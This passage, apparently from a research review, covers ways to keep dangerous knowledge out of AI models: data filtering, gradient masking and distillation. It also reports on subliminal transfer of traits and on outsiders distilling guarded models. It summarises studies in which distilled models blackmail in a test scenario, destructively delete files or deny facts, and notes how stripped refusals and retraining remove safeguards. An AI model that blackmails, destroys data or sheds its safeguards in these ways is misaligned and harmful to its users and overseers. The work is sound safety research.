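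Their best-known result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine at 1.8 billion parameters. They estimated that an unfiltered model would need only one 7,000th of the compute they used to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal. For document filtering, the figure was about one 30th.

In this kind of experiment, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of the model's size. A 7,000-fold cut in compute therefore means a model √7,000 ≈ 84 times smaller, with about 21 million parameters. On medical text, the filtered model performed like a model of that size. But the smallest model Rathi and Radford describe training had 61 million parameters, so the figure seems to rely on extending a trend line beyond the measured models, and "thousands" is a safer reading than 7,000. The figure compares two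 ways of pretraining, so it does not measure the compute an attacker would need to restore the skill by retraining, which is far less.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model learns too. Larger models gain more from the subject's own content, which a filtered model cannot get elsewhere. The trend is encouraging for commercial models, but neither study tested models close in size to the largest of them.

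In Rathi and Radford's question-answering tests, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in the humanities or in science outside biology and medicine. On common health questions, the token-filtered models' correctness scores were a tenth or less of the unfiltered model's, and one answer began with the false claim that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

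Rathi and Radford also tested whether models with little medical knowledge could learn to refuse medical questions. They trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes the task easy because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, filtered models should struggle to tell medical topics apart, and they were indeed poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could not easily have them refuse one and discuss the other.

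### Confining a subject to removable weights

Every filter misses some material, and the model learns from what gets through. Gradient routing is meant to limit this problem. The developer trains the model on all the data but steers what it learns about one subject into particular weights, then deletes those weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* develops a version called selective gradient masking.

Its main experiment trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. In each layer, the researchers reserved 1 of 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each word further. Training then treated text in three ways:

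1. Articles labelled as biology ran through the whole network, but the researchers set the gradients of all the ordinary weights to zero, so only the reserved weights changed.
2. A tenth of the other articles ran with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
3. The remaining articles trained the whole network in the normal way.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, and whatever the model had stored there was gone.

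A small example shows why this can work despite a missing label. Suppose the model's output on some point of biology is r + f, where r comes from the ordinary weights and f from the reserved ones, and the right output is 1. r starts at 0, and labelled articles change only f, raising it to 0.9. The model then trains on an article that makes the same point but that the classifier missed. The error is 0.1, so with the squared error ½(r + f − 1)² and a step size of 0.1, r rises by 0.01. A model trained on filtered text has no f, so its error on the missed article is 1 and r rises by 0.1. After the developer deletes f, the masked model keeps a tenth of what the filtered model learned from the same article.

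When the researchers measured gradients in a real network, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved weights, even though nothing forced it to. They tested the effect on a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same stories, the model would have learned from all of them. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though that is a narrow range of very small models.

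Masking slightly slows learning of everything else. An ordinary model could have reached the masked model's level on general subjects with 5% less compute. An earlier version of gradient routing was far less efficient because it also disturbed the training signal passing through the rest of the network. By the end of training, it had reached about the same level as a model trained on filtered text had a fifth of the way through.

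Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each a small removable module. The developer can switch each module on or off separately, so one training run replaces five models trained on differently filtered data and uses a fifth of the compute. With 800 million parameters and complete labels, the results closely matched those of filtering.

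With half the labels missing, the modules removed more than filtering did, but still little. On the removed subjects, the model performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the work, describes the results as preliminary and has not applied the method to any production model.

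### How fast a filtered model relearns

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens of hostile training, which consisted of two passes through 24,453 papers on dual-use biology and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers acknowledge that this resistance is modest in absolute terms, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the bigger obstacle, noting that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts the network's internal activity on dangerous text.

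Filtering looks much weaker in other experiments. Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, needed only 1.5 times as much medical text as an RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered one, although token removal raised that to 13 times. Glarou and Jaggi needed 0.10 million tokens to bring a filtered model of about 1 billion parameters up to the unfiltered model's level. A model a quarter of that size in *Beyond Data Filtering* needed 85 million tokens of biology after ordinary filtering, 92 million after stricter filtering or gradient masking, and 13 million after RMU.

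Much of this spread probably comes from differences between the tests. *Deep Ignorance* counted correct answers, while the other studies measured how well a model predicts text. In both medical studies, the attacker trained on research papers from the PubMed archive and tried to match an unfiltered model that had learned from educational web pages. The attacked model's score therefore rose as it learned how medical papers are written, which takes little text and isn't dangerous. In the Wikipedia study, every model already knew the style, so the attacker mostly had to teach biology. The corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), and the filtered models needed well over half that amount to catch up. Relearning figures from different studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

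### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The Wikipedia experiment shows most clearly how removal affects related knowledge. It compares gradient masking with two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The figures below show how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match the model produced by each method. A negative figure means it would need more.

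| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out related subjects too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models gained on general subjects because articles on those subjects replaced the deleted ones. Medicine and related subjects lost 7% even when their own articles stayed in, since biology helps a model understand them. The researchers expect that a perfect biology filter would hurt performance on these subjects more, because it would also remove the biology in medical articles. The stricter filter raised the percentage lost by only one point for biology but by 60 points for related subjects.

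Masking falls between the two filters on related subjects and does better than both on biology. An ordinary model would need a twentieth of the compute to match the 95% result and a hundredth to match the 99% result, a fivefold difference. Whether that difference justifies the extra loss in medicine depends on how dangerous the remaining knowledge of the subject is.

Token filtering was meant to ease this conflict, but Rathi and Radford still saw a slight drop on biology questions, and a comparison by Glarou and Jaggi is less favourable. At 521 million parameters, document filtering raised the loss on correct medical answers by 1.37 and on correct biology answers by 0.40. Token filtering raised them by 2.61 and 0.72. The increase for biology was therefore 0.29 times the increase for medicine with document filtering and 0.28 times with token filtering, and the two ratios were similarly close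 at the other three model sizes. Token filtering removed more medical knowledge, but it also removed proportionately more biology. Unlike Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi did not set the two filters to do equal damage to medicine, and they scored answers to questions instead of the prediction of papers. The advantage of token filtering may depend on which of these two abilities a developer cares about.

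The word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes terms that also appear in useful material, such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so a page on how vaccination works could easily contain two listed terms and be removed. Chen and colleagues found that chemistry and biology suffered most when they set their filter too aggressively. Roland and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

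Hacking is likely to be hard to remove by filtering pretraining data, because it draws on ordinary programming, which no developer wants to filter out. Roland and colleagues removed research papers on cybersecurity and tested how well the model predicted similar papers, but that is weak evidence of whether it could find a flaw in a program. A developer can still leave hacking tasks out of later training.

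### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. An AI agent with web search could find such material itself. *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts that gradient masking shares this weakness but does not test it.

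Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's handling of dangerous text from any source. Models with both defences resisted these questions even when given the answer. But when an attacker retrained the model and then supplied the abstract, every combination of defences failed.

The researchers point out that a person who can find a document can also read it without the model's help. This is a fair reply for a single fact but less convincing for a project that draws on dozens of papers. A filtered model's success on questions that anyone can answer from an abstract also doesn't show that it could combine those papers into a plan. A model that mistakes bone cysts for bacteria would presumably struggle to do so, but none of these studies tested this.

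The weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such a company could connect a filtered model to a library of dual-use research only for trusted users.

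## Choosing which of the teacher's outputs the student sees

A developer that has a strong model can ask it to write the student's training text, whereas filters on pretraining data have to work with text that people have already written. The developer can request demonstrations of the skills it wants the student to have and avoid other subjects, without changing the teacher.

In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt proposed using distillation in this way to control what a model knows and can do. Most of the essay is about using the same procedure to copy the abilities, but not the motives, of a model that may be secretly working against its developer into a new model.

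### Demonstrations made to order

Developers training a strong model for the first time have little choice of data, because they need whatever makes the model most capable. Once trained, the model can produce demonstrations on any subject, in any proportion. Greenblatt's extreme case is a capable model with very little explicit knowledge of AI. Deleting everything about AI from the original training data might reduce the model's ability too much, for instance because a model may learn to act as an effective agent sooner if it understands in the abstract what an AI is. The student only has to copy an effective agent rather than discover how to be one.

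To build such a student, the developer would first choose prompts. It might ask the teacher to repair accounting software, draft contracts and plan deliveries, but ask nothing about machine learning. The developer would then save the teacher's trajectories, which are the full records of what it wrote and did during these tasks.

The next step is to screen the teacher's outputs. Greenblatt suggests a hierarchy for catching misbehaviour in trajectories, with a cheap AI model reading everything at the bottom and human judgment at the top. The same arrangement would suit screening for forbidden subjects. Screening is easier once the teacher has finished training, because it is no longer learning. During training, a model rewarded for success will gradually learn to exploit any gap in a screen that affects its rewards.

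The developer then trains a student on the remaining trajectories. To control what the student knows, Greenblatt favours starting from random weights or from a weaker model with less world knowledge. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a model trained to imitate another can keep its old skills in its weights. The choice rules out the cheapest student, the teacher's own base model (the model as it stood after pretraining), because that model has already been trained on a great deal of text about AI. Greenblatt expects distillation to cost less than the training it copies, but he is much surer of this when the student is that base model.

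Finally, the developer tests the student and tries again. A relearning test against an oracle model would be the strictest check, although training an oracle would take a lot of compute for a subject as pervasive as AI. If each run takes little compute, the developer can also leave out one batch of demonstrations, retrain, and see whether a particular behaviour goes away.

Greenblatt has several doubts about this method. A capable student can work some things out for itself, so he compares the method to taking away practice the model would otherwise have had. The student may also infer things from how the teacher works, since trajectories that never mention AI still show an AI's habits and limits, and perhaps hint at thoughts the teacher never wrote down. Developers can't easily predict which knowledge a student will need, so they have a reason to keep adding more. And a teacher working against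 its developer might hide information in the demonstrations. Greenblatt rates distillation techniques in general as mildly to moderately promising, and he reports no experiments on this one.

### Probabilities for words that never appear

Lee and colleagues had tried something similar in preliminary experiments, which they described in an online discussion of their paper. They left the teacher unchanged and removed the forget set from the text used to distill the student. This worked when the teacher could handle English and Korean and the student trained only on English. It failed when they tried to remove stories about trees from a set of simple children's stories, because the student still did well on the tree stories.

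They think the difference comes from how similar the two kinds of text are. A student trained on full probabilities learns from every word to which the teacher gave a probability, including words that the text doesn't contain. Suppose a company has data centres in Oslo and Lima, and the developer wants to withhold knowledge of the one in Lima. It deletes every sentence that mentions Lima, but keeps "The company has a data centre in Oslo." For the last word, a teacher that has learned about both might give Oslo a probability of 0.55 and Lima 0.40. Training then pushes the student toward giving Lima a probability of 0.40, even though the word appears nowhere in its training text.

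In the middle of an English paragraph, the teacher assigns Korean words almost no probability, and those small probabilities contain almost no information about Korean grammar. Stories, by contrast, have many points where the next words could either mention a tree or not. Biology and software probably have many such points too. A passage about a harmless virus could at several points continue as a passage about a dangerous one, and a program that checks the length of its input differs by a line or two from one that an attacker can exploit.

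A developer can close this gap by training on text alone, so that the student never sees the teacher's 0.40 probability for Lima. If the teacher writes the sentences, about 40% of them will name Lima, but a screen can find and discard those. The student needs more text with this approach.

Lee and colleagues concluded that changing the teacher's predictions works better than filtering what the student sees. One reader objected that an unlearned teacher may behave much like a filter, giving noise on text it classifies as harmful and its original probabilities on everything else. If so, it would still give Lima 0.40 at the end of the harmless sentence, and unlearning would gain nothing over filtering. He was about 60% sure of this. The researchers guessed that small differences on harmless text do matter, but had not tested this. Their trial with tree stories gives the objection some support,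 because the student of an unlearned teacher was easy to retrain there too.

### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

A student trained only on a teacher's text can pick up one of the teacher's traits even when no one can find anything in the text to remove. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. They told the teacher in a hidden instruction that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time. They then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and threw away any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the hidden instruction.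 Then they asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, while the student trained on numbers from a teacher that had been told it loved wolves mentioned them in 50.4%.

The first thing this requires is that teacher and student share, or nearly share, the same starting weights. A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why. Let its output on number prompts be u + 2v and its liking for wolves be u, with both weights at 0 to begin with. The teacher is this model after someone has raised u to 0.1, so its number output is also 0.1. A student that starts from the original weights trains on numbers alone until it matches. Gradient descent changes v twice as fast as u, because v counts double in the output, so training ends at u = 0.02 and v = 0.04:

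0.02 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.1.

The student has acquired a fifth of the teacher's liking for wolves without being trained on any questions about animals. Suppose a second student starts at u = 0 and v = 0.2. Its number output is 0.4, which is 0.3 too high. Training lowers u by 0.06 and v by 0.12, so this student ends up liking wolves less than before. Most of the mismatch that training corrected came from the student's different starting point rather than from anything to do with wolves.

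Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first case. If the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, a single, sufficiently small training step toward the teacher's outputs can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. The theorem doesn't give the size of the change in weights, which can be negligible in a large model.

It often is, according to Nief and colleagues. Their students trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each matrix of weights W₀ and learns only a small addition to it:

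W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here α scales the addition. The rank r sets the width of the two thin matrices B and A, and so how much the addition can express. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training only 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The wolf preference passed most strongly at rank 32. It fell to 22.0% at rank 256 and to 10.3% at rank 512, close to the original model's rate. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank.

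The preference also depended on the wording around the question. Both training and testing used Qwen's standard opening instruction, which tells the model its name and maker. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the wolf rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Much of the effect came from the model's processing of the word "Qwen", which it had seen in every training example.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector, a single direction in the model's internal activity. They found the teacher's vector by averaging the change that the hidden instruction made to its internal activity. Adding this vector to an ordinary copy of the model produced much the same preference. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gave the student a vector pointing roughly the same way, and cancelling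 that vector removed more than half of the effect.

This explains why only some traits pass from teacher to student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the better an animal's vector worked when added directly, the better the preference for that animal tended to pass through numbers. Both methods failed for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. This also explains why the teacher and student need shared weights, because different models represent the same idea by different directions. Adding its own vector to OLMo, another open-weight model, made OLMo worse at predicting number lists that Qwen had written. Like Nief and colleagues, Blank and colleagues found that preferences did not transfer when they trained all the weights.

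This is mostly good news for a developer that distils into randomly initialised weights, and so trains every weight. A developer that saves money by distilling a strong model back into its own base model has more to worry about, especially if it uses LoRA.

### An agent that learned to delete files

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a habit of deleting things, which, unlike a love of wolves, could do damage. They used AI agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, such as handling a file that contained attack code. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for unrelated tasks, such as listing a directory or producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of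 25 patterns such as "delete", "purge", "clean" and "trash", then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could delete the file or do something milder, like archiving it or flagging it for review. The original model's first action was destructive in 1.2% of trials, and the student's was in 35.5%. An earlier version of the study, with only 20 test tasks, found larger effects.

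Part of the increase was unrelated to deletion. A student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks also chose destructive actions more often, in 16.4% of trials. The fine-tuned teachers all wrote short plans that committed immediately to one action, whereas the original model wrote longer plans with several steps. A student that copies the short style acts sooner, and some of its actions are destructive. The better comparison is with a student whose teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool swapped for a reversible one. That student chose destructive actions in 6.9% of trials.

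Dang and colleagues then let the agents look around before acting, giving them up to eight turns and tools that actually changed the simulated files and accounts.

| Model | Destructive action first | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 8B | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

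Here the effect of style almost vanished, but the habit remained. This is the strongest evidence in the study, though the size of the effect is very uncertain, since three training runs with different random seeds gave deletion rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in the single-turn test.

The researchers also had a second model read the surviving plans and flag anything that hinted at disposal. It removed one of 1,200 plans, and the average deletion rate did not fall. The surviving plans were, by one measure, milder than those of the reversible-action teacher, so a student that copied only the visible choices should have become more cautious.

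Dang and colleagues could not determine how the habit passed to the student. One possibility is the filter, which removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the other teachers', so the student trained on an unusual selection of tasks. In most comparisons, students whose data had lost more plans deleted more, though chance could explain the pattern. But larger teachers, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, lost few plans to the filter and still passed the habit on. If selection does contribute, a reviewer could approve every remaining example and miss the problem, because it would lie in which examples were removed.

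Whether the habit passes between different models is less clear. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama taught Qwen, the deletion rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but the rate for one of the three students fell to 3.6%. The random-task teacher had produced a bigger rise in the same single-turn test, so the rise in Qwen may mostly reflect style. The evidence is better for a smaller Llama taught by the larger one, which left something destroyed in 40.9% of episodes in the multi-turn test, up from 25.0% before training.

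### Deleting examples and replacing them

In other experiments, traits have passed between models with different starting weights, where the subliminal mechanism should hardly work. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers) examined two odd behaviours of Gemini models: doubting that the year is 2026 when summarising a document dated 2026, and blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 varied prompts. The student showed both behaviours when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when they came from other companies' models given the same prompts.

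They then tried to remove the cause. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect on the student's confusion about dates, but keeping them and substituting another model's answers eliminated it. The same happened with blackmail and the 540 prompts that involved role-play.

Google DeepMind suggests that when examples of a behaviour are missing, the student infers it from similar behaviour elsewhere in the data. If a different teacher supplied those examples, the student would not need to infer the behaviour. The researchers don't know whether the student learns from mild versions of the trait that filters miss, or forms a general picture of the character behind the answers and acts accordingly.

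Arthur Conmy, in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026), got similar results with public models and a small budget. One of Google's Gemma models blackmails almost every time in the test. Training Nvidia's Nemotron on that model's answers raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while keeping them but replacing their answers with those of a model that seldom blackmails lowered it to 8.7%. The trait did not pass to every student. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers blackmailed in at most 1% of trials.

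Conmy also tested political censorship, which is closer to withheld knowledge. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of documented facts on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model trained on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general requests. A classifier found only four examples that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects, and Conmy removed them. The student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before training. When Conmy added 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model, the rate fell to around 5%. He notes that follow-up work points to ordinary political content in the training data as a possible cause, in which case the data was more closely related to the censored subjects than it looked.

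The choice of teacher also matters in ways that are hard to predict. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a base model called itself Claude in 52.8% of samples after training on a Claude model's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on human-written answers. Training on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 had little such effect.

Replacing the teacher's answers works for a trait because the developer has better answers to use instead, but it has no such substitute for a skill it wants to withhold. Training on refusals teaches the student to refuse, and training on wrong answers may teach it to fail on purpose, so neither result shows that the student lacks the skill.

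### A finance student with a DeepSeek teacher

An experiment from July 2026 suggests the opposite. CTGT, a San Francisco company, used the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher to improve the financial reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. DeepSeek refuses many political questions about China or answers them in the government's favour. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* (2026), by CTGT's founder Cyril Gorlla, reported that the student did not pick up this behaviour.

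The company built its test to separate censorship from general caution. It wrote 152 pairs of questions, one about China and a similar one about somewhere else, such as the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI models from different companies scored every answer from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of 96 scores given by people. A model that answered all questions about painful history cautiously would score about the same on both questions in a pair. On the core political questions, the gap between DeepSeek's two scores averaged 45.45 points. Every student's gap was within one point of that of the model it started from.

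This is a clear negative result for one narrow task. Semafor, which first reported the work, points out that it covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. Gorlla expected it not to, because DeepSeek and GPT-OSS don't share starting weights and the finance data contained nothing sensitive about China. The dataset was also small. CTGT reports checking 220 training prompts and 181 answers kept for training, about a hundredth of what Conmy used.

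The evidence that the student learned finance from DeepSeek is weaker than the headline suggests. CTGT's best-known score, 83.61% on the FinanceReasoning test, came from a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected answers. That version beat the much larger Kimi K3 only under a tight limit on answer length, which cut off many of Kimi's solutions. Gorlla says that distillation worked well for the student that DeepSeek taught, but gives no score.

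CTGT also has something to gain. It sells distilled models to financial firms, and according to Semafor it has discussed the findings with US officials who are deciding how to treat Chinese models. The company says the models it ships to customers don't use Chinese ones. It has published its questions and code so others can repeat the test.

The results of Conmy and CTGT are compatible because their students started from different points. Conmy's student was a base model that learned how to behave as an assistant from Qwen's answers to all kinds of requests. CTGT's student was a finished assistant with settled ways of answering political questions, and a small amount of finance training did not change them. A developer that distils a general-purpose model from scratch is in Conmy's position, since the student has to learn its whole manner of answering from its training data. Narrow training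 data protects against unwanted traits, but it also limits what the student can do.

### Traits and skills

In most of these experiments, the student could already do what it started doing more often. Llama could already call a deletion tool, and the test listed several. Naming a wolf or denying an event the model has read about also takes no new ability. Training changed which of its available responses the student gave, and this change can be very small. In the animal experiments, it came largely from one direction in the model's internal activity.

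Writing a working exploit for a software flaw, by contrast, takes detailed knowledge of how programs manage memory and what defences they have, and a long series of steps in which one mistake can ruin the attempt. A student without this knowledge would have to get it from lists of numbers or plans for reading files. Such data may not pass on even a fairly simple rule. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to destroy things only when a certain phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this behaviour. They caution that the teacher had learned the rule only weakly, which may explain the failure instead.

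The closest thing to a skill passing through unrelated data comes from Mansurov and colleagues, who found that training on number sequences slightly raised a small Qwen model's score on a school science test. The model's pretraining data included plenty of science, so the number sequences may have helped it use that knowledge or match the style of the test. Hinton's student model did learn to recognise 3s without any in its training images, but it learned from the teacher's full probabilities on closely related images. None of these experiments tested exploit writing or anything of similar complexity, so they don't show whether a skill like that could pass through unrelated data.

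Traits can still affect which skills a model shows. A student that starts from an existing model's weights may know how to write an exploit but decline to. A more willing teacher could pass on its willingness through screened data and bring out a skill that the data never taught. A student that starts from random weights has no such skill to bring out, and is more likely to acquire one from related data that looks harmless, such as demonstrations of finding and fixing bugs.

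## Distilling another company's guarded model

A developer that distils its own model chooses the student's training data, but an outsider who distils a commercial model through its paid interface can use only the answers the interface returns. If the company blocks answers about hacking or weapons, the outsider's training data will lack them. Most of the safeguards won't carry over either, because they are largely separate programs, and the outsider can delete any refusals from the data. The student may therefore be less capable than the teacher on the blocked subjects, yet refuse fewer requests for help with them.

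### What reaches the outsider's student

Suppose an outsider sends a guarded model 1,000 requests, and a safeguard classifier blocks 20 of them because they involve breaking into computers. The outsider deletes the 20 refusals and trains a student model on the other 980 exchanges. The student has seen no answers about breaking into computers, but it has also never seen the teacher refuse a request. It also has no copy of the classifier, which produced none of the training text. If someone later asks the student for help with an attack, it will probably try, using whatever skill it gained elsewhere.

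The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that someone could copy a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. Some caution may still pass to the student, much as Conmy's Llama student picked up Qwen's denials from answers on ordinary subjects. But the outsider can train that caution away, and so can anyone else if the outsider publishes the student's weights. Subliminal learning is unlikely to transfer the blocked skills, since the two models don't share starting weights.

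An outsider can use a teacher model for more than its answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four uses of a stronger model: writing training examples, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning up data from other sources, and grading the student's own attempts at a task. Grading matters most when success is hard to check. It takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program has been moved to another programming language without breaking any feature, but a simple program can check whether an attack on a test machine worked. An outsider who wants a student to practise hacking therefore doesn't need a teacher that will discuss it. Pretraining will also have exposed the student to a good deal of text about computer security, unless someone filtered it out.

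### Students trained on refusals

An outsider who wanted to copy the teacher's caution as well as its skills could send it harmful prompts and train the student on the refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* because safety training works less well in languages other than English. They sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, including English and Bengali, and fine-tuned three small open-weight models on its responses. They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some of them in languages missing from the training data.

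The teacher gave an unsafe answer to 3.1% of the test prompts. All three students gave unsafe answers more often after training than before, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The figures below are percentages of prompts that got an unsafe answer.

| Student | Before training | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
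| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Chance could explain Llama's increase, but not the other two. The increase for Gemma was nearly as large when the researchers trained all its weights instead of using LoRA, and three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters also became less safe.

The last column points to borderline responses as one cause. About a third of o1-mini's responses were careful discussions near the edge of what is allowed, on subjects such as controversial history or an unsafe role-play, rather than plain refusals. A small student can copy the willingness to discuss such things without the judgment about where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, two of the students became safer than they had been before training. Training on the full set of responses also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by 5 to 8 points, and dropping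 the borderline responses did little to restore it.

All three students had already had safety training, and the researchers compared each one only with itself before fine-tuning. Some of the damage may therefore come from fine-tuning in general, which can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a student will become as safe as its teacher by imitating the teacher's written refusals.

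### From harmless work to offensive skill

Blocking dangerous answers keeps a skill from the student only if the permitted answers don't teach it, and in software security they teach much of it. An engineer repairing a memory error has to find the faulty code, work out which inputs reach it, make the program crash to confirm the fault, write a patch, and check that the patched program survives the same input. An attacker takes the same first three steps, then tries to turn the crash into control of the machine. A student that imitates thousands of repairs practices these shared steps. It also learns habits that any long technical job needs, such as reading unfamiliar code, running tools and recovering when a plan fails.

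OpenAI gives this overlap as a reason for its November 2026 study of how cyber skills pass from teacher to student. The study compared two kinds of training data for students that all started from the same pretrained model. One contained what a user normally sees: the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning, and its tool use. The other added the teacher's exact reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides from users.

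According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish newspaper's account of the study, the teacher's tasks were programming and defensive security. After the first round of fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of computation tested, and the other student did better at lower levels. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* says the tests were cybersecurity benchmarks and the further training was reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for success. Neither report names the benchmarks or gives the size of the difference.

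The results may be split because the student trained on exact traces had learned to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computation to finish. OpenAI concluded that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills, but the evidence is mixed, since the advantage from the hidden traces shrank or reversed once the students had practised. The study also compares one distilled student with another, so it measures what hidden reasoning adds, but not how much offensive skill the students had already gained from ordinary visible answers. A classifier that screens for dangerous requests would still leave those answers available.

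Other research also suggests that hiding the reasoning offers limited protection. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that after later reinforcement learning, distilling from easily obtained outputs improved reasoning as much as distilling from full hidden traces. They argue that researchers usually test defences too early, straight after distillation, whereas a real competitor would keep training. OpenAI reports that the average success rate of one kind of automated attempt to extract hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, a competitor that keeps training may lose little by not having the hidden reasoning.

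The problem also occurs outside software. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning an open model on a guarded model's harmless outputs increased the open model's harmful capability in chemistry.

### How Kimi K3 performed

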